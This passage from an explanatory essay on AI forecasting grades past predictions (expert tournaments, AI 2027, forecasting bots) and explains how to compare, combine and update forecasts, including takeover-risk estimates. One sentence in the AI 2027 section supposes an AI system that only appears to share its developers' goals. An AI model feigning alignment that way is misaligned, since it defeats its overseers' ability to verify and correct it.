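| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four outcomes had one main cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If we count them as a single surprise, the experts' view of AI explained events about three times as well as the superforecasters' view. Multiplying the probabilities would raise that ratio to about 65, but that would treat the outcomes as independent.

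The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed. Someone who responded to the AI results by expecting every technology to arrive sooner would have made these two errors worse.

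Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. But the correlations between accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

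A link between skill and worry could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If the true correlation were 0.3, but only a tenth of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, the observed correlation would be about 0.1, which a study of 169 people could easily miss. The result is still good evidence against a strong link, and it means the superforecasters' poor record on AI tests doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

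More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later group predicted results on AI tests much more accurately. The newsletter AI Digest invited readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

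| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
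| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but wrong on both social measures. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, which was almost twice what they expected, and greatly overestimated how much the public would worry. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, typical growth assumptions would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion.

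People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast AI test scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think the tests have little to do with replacing workers, so accuracy in forecasting the scores does not settle the disagreement between the two groups.

Todd's review, published in October 2026, also covers the following year. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, the monthly expert panel, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had not expected a score that high until about 2030.

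Todd gives two reasons for the error. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would continue, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a score, so a comparable rise from 10% would take it closer to 20% than to 12%.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

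The economy as a whole is the main exception. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who correctly predicted the test results and expected them to lead to mass unemployment by 2026 would have been wrong about unemployment.

Todd concludes that company leaders were the only group who were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to eighteen. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much worse record for prominent figures. Of its five settled predictions, only the one that AI would win Olympiad gold came true. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that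 year.

The two assessments differ partly because a late event counts as a miss in the ledger, while Todd asks how late it was. By August 2026, for example, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in its production codebases, so Amodei's prediction was too early but right about the direction, at least for his own company. The ledger also has no named author, and it consists of the most attention-grabbing predictions, very few of which have been settled. But its last miss, Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, is five years overdue, so Todd's rule of thumb would have been a poor guide to it.

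### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

The largest error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to first solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. AI solved one of these seven in September 2026, and by October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

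The researchers' median date was about 28 years too late, but a median can make a forecast look more certain than it was. Someone who believed in December 2024 that there was a 50% chance of a solution by 2054, with the same chance every year, should have given about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. The result was very surprising by this forecast, but not impossible.

Later forecasts show how much a question's deadline affects the score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.16, although it doesn't show that the expert expected a solution as early as 2026. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander,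 2026). Their forecast scores 0.90, even though they had seen another year of progress and the solution was at most a few months away.

A few people did expect it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted a breakthrough of this kind in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but anyone who looks back after an event will find someone who guessed right. They would need to see that person's other forecasts to know whether it was skill.

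### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* attached dates to many of its numbers, so people could check them as events unfolded. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded the 2025 part by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's value rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, taking six months instead of two, so by this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

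Across all categories, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, though the size of the largest training run probably was not. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. AI's help with research was also behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it helped at the start.

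The 65% average depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the 15 numbers. Seven were about computing power, and giving all 15 equal weight would have raised the average to 75%. The two averaged the categories instead because they are more interested in what AI can do with computing power than in how much of it companies have. It can also be unclear what was predicted. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

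Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up. AI agents appeared as personal assistants that few people used, while coding agents began to change programmers' work. But the scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead among the top American companies was two months at most. Agents also did not take many instructions through office chat programs. The scenario predicted that AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in the summer of 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It is debatable whether this contradicts the prediction, which excluded behaviour that users had asked for, because users had partly provoked Grok.

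A reader of the grading pointed out that it covers test scores and revenue much better than the scenario's central claims about whether AI has the goals its developers intend. Until something goes badly wrong, the record would look the same whether an AI system shares those goals or only appears to.

The scenario placed the progress from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. At 90%, the same arithmetic gives a period from about March 2027 to the spring of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned that this method is too simple, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for this slower growth moved the dates for the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

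By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, AI's contribution to research had moved from behind the scenario's schedule to five months ahead. It had taken 19 months to reach the level the scenario predicted after 24, about 126% of the predicted pace. This measure is the most important for the scenario's main claim, but it is also one of the hardest to observe, and informed people dispute the estimates behind both the February and November figures.

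*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside tally from the first anniversary of the AI 2027 scenario, follows 53 predictions. It lists 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. Another 13 were still emerging and nine were not yet testable. The success rate is 51% across all the predictions but 87% among those with a clear verdict, so readers need to know which rate a headline uses.

### How much the record can prove

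Scoring forecasters reliably takes more independent questions about AI than have been resolved so far. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by an average of 0.02, but the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. We would need about 400 independent questions to be reasonably sure that the first forecaster is better. The tournament has resolved 38 questions, only a few of them about AI. Adding questions about more AI tests helps less than it seems to, because one better model can raise the scores on all of them.

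The record also covers a short period in which AI improved unusually fast, which favors anyone who habitually expects rapid change. Before 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that the faster trend would last, so people who predicted it would may have had better judgment or only better luck. Their forecasts for a slower period would help show which it was.

Longer records exist but are hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether its 48% full-hit rate is impressive or poor depends on how bold the predictions were. Hit-or-miss grades don't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check the calibration.

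Finally, forecasts of the events that matter most have hardly been tested. AI did not take over the world in 2025, but this is weak evidence about who was right. If one person had given a takeover that year a 1% chance and another 10%, its absence would favour the first forecast by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Many years without a takeover would be stronger evidence, but the most alarming forecasts are about the next few years.

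### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026 AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether a candidate will win an election or a price will pass a given level. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

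The comparison with people is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. The AI systems therefore answered different questions, and the institute adjusted statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had criticised the benchmark months earlier. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists superforecasters' complaints, including that many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where fast access to data matters more than judgment. They also noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually win by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to raise these objections, but they are reasonable.

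A direct contest had much the same result. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the gap at 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. A gap at least as large as the summer one would be very likely even if the two teams were equally good. However, four of the ten professionals each still scored higher than every bot.

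In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a more open Metaculus tournament. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches but no longer thinks people can dismiss the bots. Their main advantage is how much they can read. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels for another. Reading this much lets a bot base almost every step of a forecast on how often similar events have happened before.

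This strength may not help much with forecasting the future of advanced AI, where people disagree about which past frequencies are relevant. The bots have also made the same mistake as people on this subject. Top human and AI forecasters both made the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem, and Alexander describes AI as a subject where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

AI systems have also had difficulty with conditional questions. Policymakers want to know both whether AI will cause a disaster and how requiring safety tests would change the chance of one. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters.

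Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose governments usually slow AI down only after a serious accident. Disasters might then be more common in futures with a slowdown, because those futures are more dangerous to begin with, even if every slowdown made people safer. To judge the policy, forecasters would have to compare futures that differ only in the policy. To test whether AI can do this, researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. They can't replay events in the real world, but the game can at least show whether a system can distinguish causation from correlation.

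AI systems' long-range forecasts are even harder to test, because today's systems are too new for anyone to have scored their ten-year predictions. Developers can test a model on past events instead, but it may have learned the outcomes in training. A good record on questions that close within months therefore does not show how well AI can predict the 2030s.

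## Comparing and combining forecasts that cannot yet be scored

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast about 2050 until then. People who have to act sooner can at least check whether two forecasts really disagree. Forecasts often disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different events.

### Matching the event, the date and the condition

Three forecasts from 2026 seem incompatible. In spring, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median year for that agreement was 2050. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Days later, Christiano told Patel that superintelligence had about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody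 slowed down.

Forecasts are easier to compare when each is converted to probabilities by the same dates. Epoch AI did this for older forecasts, using 2030, 2050 and 2100. Its figures for Cotra's biological anchors report are 8%, 47% and 78%. For LEAP, multiplying the 80% by the panel's conditional figures gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That puts the unconditional median around 2057, seven years after the headline year.

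These figures are approximate because medians do not strictly multiply. The median answers to two questions can come from different people, as in this invented panel of three:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 95% | 30% | 29% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 29% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median expert's forecast for 2050 is 29%. Measuring the size of this error for LEAP requires the individual answers.

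If the yearly chance is constant and the total reaches 20% by 2039, LEAP's figure for the end of 2027 is about 3%. But LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, and most panellists have to agree that it exists, whereas TED-AI might exist only inside a company. If sale and recognition come two years after the system is built, the comparison should use LEAP's figure for the end of 2029, which is about 6%.

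The other two forecasts need to be adjusted for a possible slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays these systems past 2027, Lifland and colleagues' range falls to 25–46%, and Christiano's one in three falls to 23%. These are minimum probabilities for AI with LEAP's level of ability, because TED-AI and superintelligence are harder to reach.

| Forecast | As published | AI with LEAP's level of ability exists by the end of 2027, slowdown possible |
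|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert, spring 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so | About 6% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down | At least 23% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody slows down | At least 25–46% |

Christiano and the AI Futures Project agree fairly well. Christiano gives a somewhat lower probability to a harder milestone, with a deadline six weeks earlier. Their probabilities are still roughly four to eight times LEAP's. Even after the two-year allowance, the LEAP panel's curve does not reach 25–46% until between 2040 and 2052.

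Some of that gap may come from the dates of the forecasts, since LEAP's survey closed about six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 would move a forecast from 6% to 23%. The panel's next answers to the same question will show whether its members think METR's report is that strong. But new evidence cannot explain the whole gap, because in April, before the survey opened, the AI Futures Project was already forecasting much earlier dates, with Kokotajlo expecting an Automated Coder by mid-2028.

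Takeover forecasts are harder to convert because LEAP asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity, which a takeover might not do. If half of all takeovers killed that many people, Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover within a year would imply a 5% chance of such a catastrophe. The median LEAP expert put the chance of one by the end of 2030 at 1%, even assuming rapid progress. The forecasts disagree unless Christiano thinks takeovers would usually leave nearly everyone alive, and he has said it is reasonably likely that many people would die.

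### Checking a forecast against constant risk

If the risk is the same every year, the total over several years is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years

A risk of 10% a year gives 27% over three years, but Christiano's three-year figure is close to 50%. The risk might rise over time. For example, 10% in the first year and about 25% in each of the next two would give about 50%. Or the two figures might assume different speeds of development. The 50% applies if companies develop AI as fast as they can, and Christiano puts the first year's risk at that speed at significantly more than 10%. A constant risk of 20% a year, for example, would give 49% over three years.

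Both explanations are probably partly right. Wells reports that Christiano told his Toronto audience that much of the risk was more than a year away. This check therefore turned up no contradiction, but multiplying his one-year figure by three, or dividing his three-year figure by three, is not a sound way to estimate forecasts he didn't give.

Applied to LEAP, the same formula gives the yearly chance of an agreed AGI, assuming there has not been one yet:

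| Period | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2039 | 1.6% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 2.6% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 2.7% |
| 2066 to 2099 | 2.0% |

The panel's combined answers are surprisingly flat. They look like those of someone who expects AGI eventually but does not think any particular decade is decisive. Individual panellists may think otherwise. If each expected a burst of progress but they disagreed about when, the panel's medians could look just as flat.

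### Combining 1% and 50%

Suppose two forecasters define an event the same way but give it probabilities of 1% and 50%. A plain average gives 25.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The forecasters' odds are 1 to 99 (0.0101) and 1 to 1, and the square root of their product is 0.1005, which is a probability of about 9%.

The choice of averaging method matters even more when one forecast is very low. At the end of the 2023 debate on AI risk, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The average of the two is 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%.

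The plain average is right for someone who thinks that one of the two forecasters has the correct model but has no idea which. The true risk is then equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The geometric mean makes more sense if the forecasters use similar models but disagree about how strong the evidence is. One may overstate its strength and the other understate it, so a value midway between them on the odds scale is a reasonable guess.

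New evidence also affects the two methods differently. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if the event is coming. The forecaster at 1% should move to about 9%, and the one at 50% to about 91%. The geometric mean gives 50% whether we combine the forecasts before or after this revision. The plain average gives 77% if we combine them before and 50% if we combine them after. The right answer is 77%, because the evidence was less surprising to the forecaster at 50%, who should now get more weight than an equal average gives.

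A more obvious weakness of the geometric mean is that one very low forecast can pull it down sharply. If the first forecaster says 0.01% instead of 1%, the combined figure drops from 9% to 1%, and a forecast of zero makes it zero whatever the others say. For this reason, some forecasting groups drop the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest. The plain average has the opposite weakness, since one alarmed forecaster among ten can keep it near 5% even if the other nine have good reasons to think the risk is tiny.

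For AI catastrophe, the plain average seems easier to defend, because the two camps use different causal models and nobody has shown which is right. But weighting the camps equally is also a judgment, and a reader who gives the worried camp a 10% chance of having the right model should combine 1% and 50% into about 6%.

Averaging dates is usually a mistake. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2060, the average is 2044, a year that both may consider unlikely. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the combined probability curve instead of a single median year. Summarized this way, an AI Impacts survey gives a 20% chance that machines could do all human tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

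### When a change of mind is reasonable

A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher at 30% and is waiting for a report. If they think there is a 25% chance that the report will raise their forecast to 60%, they must expect the forecast to fall to 20% otherwise, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

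Rises and falls can still differ in likelihood. As *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains, a long run of small moves in one direction is normal when a large move in the other direction is possible but unlikely. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster, spread evenly over ten months, it should drop to 9.1% after a month without one, and it will most likely keep dropping every month. The small chance of a jump to 100% balances these declines.

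A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates that someone who gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, would typically change their forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points a week. Someone whose forecast barely changes may therefore be reasoning well.

Dates can drift for the same reason. If a forecaster gives AGI a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, their median date is always about 34 years away, so it moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. They would seem to keep postponing a failed prediction, although their estimate of the yearly chance never changed. A run of revisions in the same direction is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it would be if each revision were equally likely to go either way.

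Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a better test, based on how far a forecast moves rather than which way. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

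In their example, someone will see two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 3/16.

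People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Overreaction is common even among people who forecast regularly, which gives some support to Tadepalli's worry that forecasters overreacted to METR's report.

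The test needs a lot of data, though. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound requires a total movement above 5 before one person's forecasts show irrationality with 95% confidence. That would take more than twenty swings of 50 percentage points each. Their tighter bound is 2.69, or about eleven such swings. A single series of forecasts can never show that someone moved too little.

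It is even less useful for judging shifts in AI dates, because dates have no fixed range, as probabilities do (0 to 1), against which to judge the size of a move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be quite normal for a rational person facing a wide enough range of outcomes. To test dates, we would need to know the variance of the forecaster's distribution at each forecast, because a rational forecaster's expected movement has to match the expected reduction in variance.

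For example, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. The squares of those two moves, in years, add up to less than 3. But in August his 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2070. Treating that range roughly as a bell curve gives a variance of nearly 300, so his revisions were much smaller than his uncertainty. The comparison is loose because the theorem is about averages and he published medians.

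The AI Futures Project could make its revisions much easier to judge by estimating the probability of the same event in every update, such as the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028, instead of changing its headline milestone.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward good forecasts on questions that nobody can settle. They divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If you expect the other team to research the question carefully and get near the truth, your best strategy is to do the same.

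Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may give lazy answers. In one of the paper's examples, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, the others have to do it too to match that person's number.

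Karger and colleagues tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary accuracy scoring, or a control group with neither. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under ordinary scoring, and both were more accurate than the control group's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the reciprocal forecasts were slightly less accurate than the ordinary ones, though not significantly so, and that the experiment's set-up differed from the method as proposed. It is uncertain how well the method works in other settings.

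The method is useful for AI policy because researchers can use it to ask forecasters directly about cause and effect, whereas a prediction market cannot pay out on what would have happened under a different law. In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, assuming that the government introduced each policy immediately and nothing else changed. Forecasters could do the same for a rule requiring AI safety tests, although nobody would ever learn the rule's true effect.

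The main flaw of reciprocal scoring is shared bias. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are usually well calibrated, so there is little reason to expect a common error. There is reason to expect one on AI, though, because Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. When top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, someone who believed the chance was 40% would have earned the best reciprocal score by saying 5%.

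Private information causes a related problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering some fact, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. But much of the best evidence on AI is inside companies. If each outsider had a 0.1% chance of learning such a fact, a team of 50 would miss it 95% of the time, and a forecaster who did know it would be rewarded for ignoring it.

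### Questions that will have answers soon

Two camps can also look for a near-term event that one expects and the other does not. Suppose Alice gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 and Bob gives it 5%, both assuming no slowdown. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours Alice's view by 12 to 1, and someone who began with equal trust in both views would now think hers 92% likely to be right. If it does not, the evidence favours Bob's view by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1, and the same person would think his 70% likely to be right.

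A short-term question that divides forecasters may have little to do with their long-term disagreements. In LEAP's spring survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037. This question is good for finding out who understands the trend in software tasks, but superforecasters and experts gave almost the same date for AGI, so the answer would do little to settle when AGI will come.

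Questions closer to the real dispute tend to be harder to settle. Outsiders may not know whether a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a slowdown would cancel Alice and Bob's test. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using forecasters' predictions of one another's judgments to identify the most informative questions. That could improve the choice of questions, but a group with a shared blind spot may also overlook the question that would reveal it.

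### Bets and interest rates

A bet makes people pay for being wrong. In a forum discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. The commenter acknowledged that the bet would not suit people who expect doom or utopia soon after AGI, because money would then be useless to them. The commenter called that view extreme, but some of the most worried people believe something close to it.

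The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. For example, the sceptic gives the worried person $1,000 now, and the worried person pays back a larger sum in three years if money still matters. A worried person who sees a 50% chance that it won't matter should accept any repayment below $2,000, while a sceptic who puts that chance at 1% should accept anything above about $1,010. Both would expect to gain from a repayment of $1,500.

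But this bet is also a loan, and the commenter noted that banks might offer better terms. If the worried person can borrow at 8% a year, $1,000 costs them about $1,260 after three years, so they have no reason to repay the sceptic more. If the sceptic can earn 4% on savings, they need at least $1,136. Anywhere between those amounts, a person who saw a 25% chance of doom would accept the same terms as one who saw 50%, so the bet is a poor measure of how worried anyone is. The sceptic also has to trust a person who expects the world to end to keep enough money to repay.

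Bets work better on milestones that leave the world intact, such as a test score or a company's revenue. Prediction markets let many people place such bets, but Alexander complains that markets cover only a small sample of questions and that people exploit the wording of the rules. On a conditional question, the market also has to refund everyone if the condition is not met.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon. When people save less and want to borrow more, interest rates rise. Because long-term real rates were low at the time, the economists concluded that investors did not expect such AI within the next thirty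 years.

In a simple version of the standard model:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience at 1%, an aversion to uneven consumption of 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. Raising expected growth to 10% brings the rate to 11%, while keeping growth at 2% and adding a 10% yearly risk of extinction brings it to 13%. The argument's main strength is that effects this large would be hard to miss. It also draws on the judgment of people with a lot of money at stake, and doesn't require agreement on what counts as AGI.

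The main flaw is that interest rates may be low only because most investors have not thought much about AI or do not believe the forecasts. In theory, better-informed traders would correct this by betting that rates will rise, but they profit only if other investors come to agree with them while there is still time to spend the money. If an AI takeover happened before then, they would earn nothing, so they have little reason to push rates to the right level.

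Interest rates also respond to government debt, central banks and ageing populations, and AI could push them either way. Companies that borrow to build data centres raise rates even if nobody expects superintelligence. Workers who expect superintelligence soon may save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI, which lowers rates. An AI takeover that left people alive and well fed would have no obvious effect on rates.
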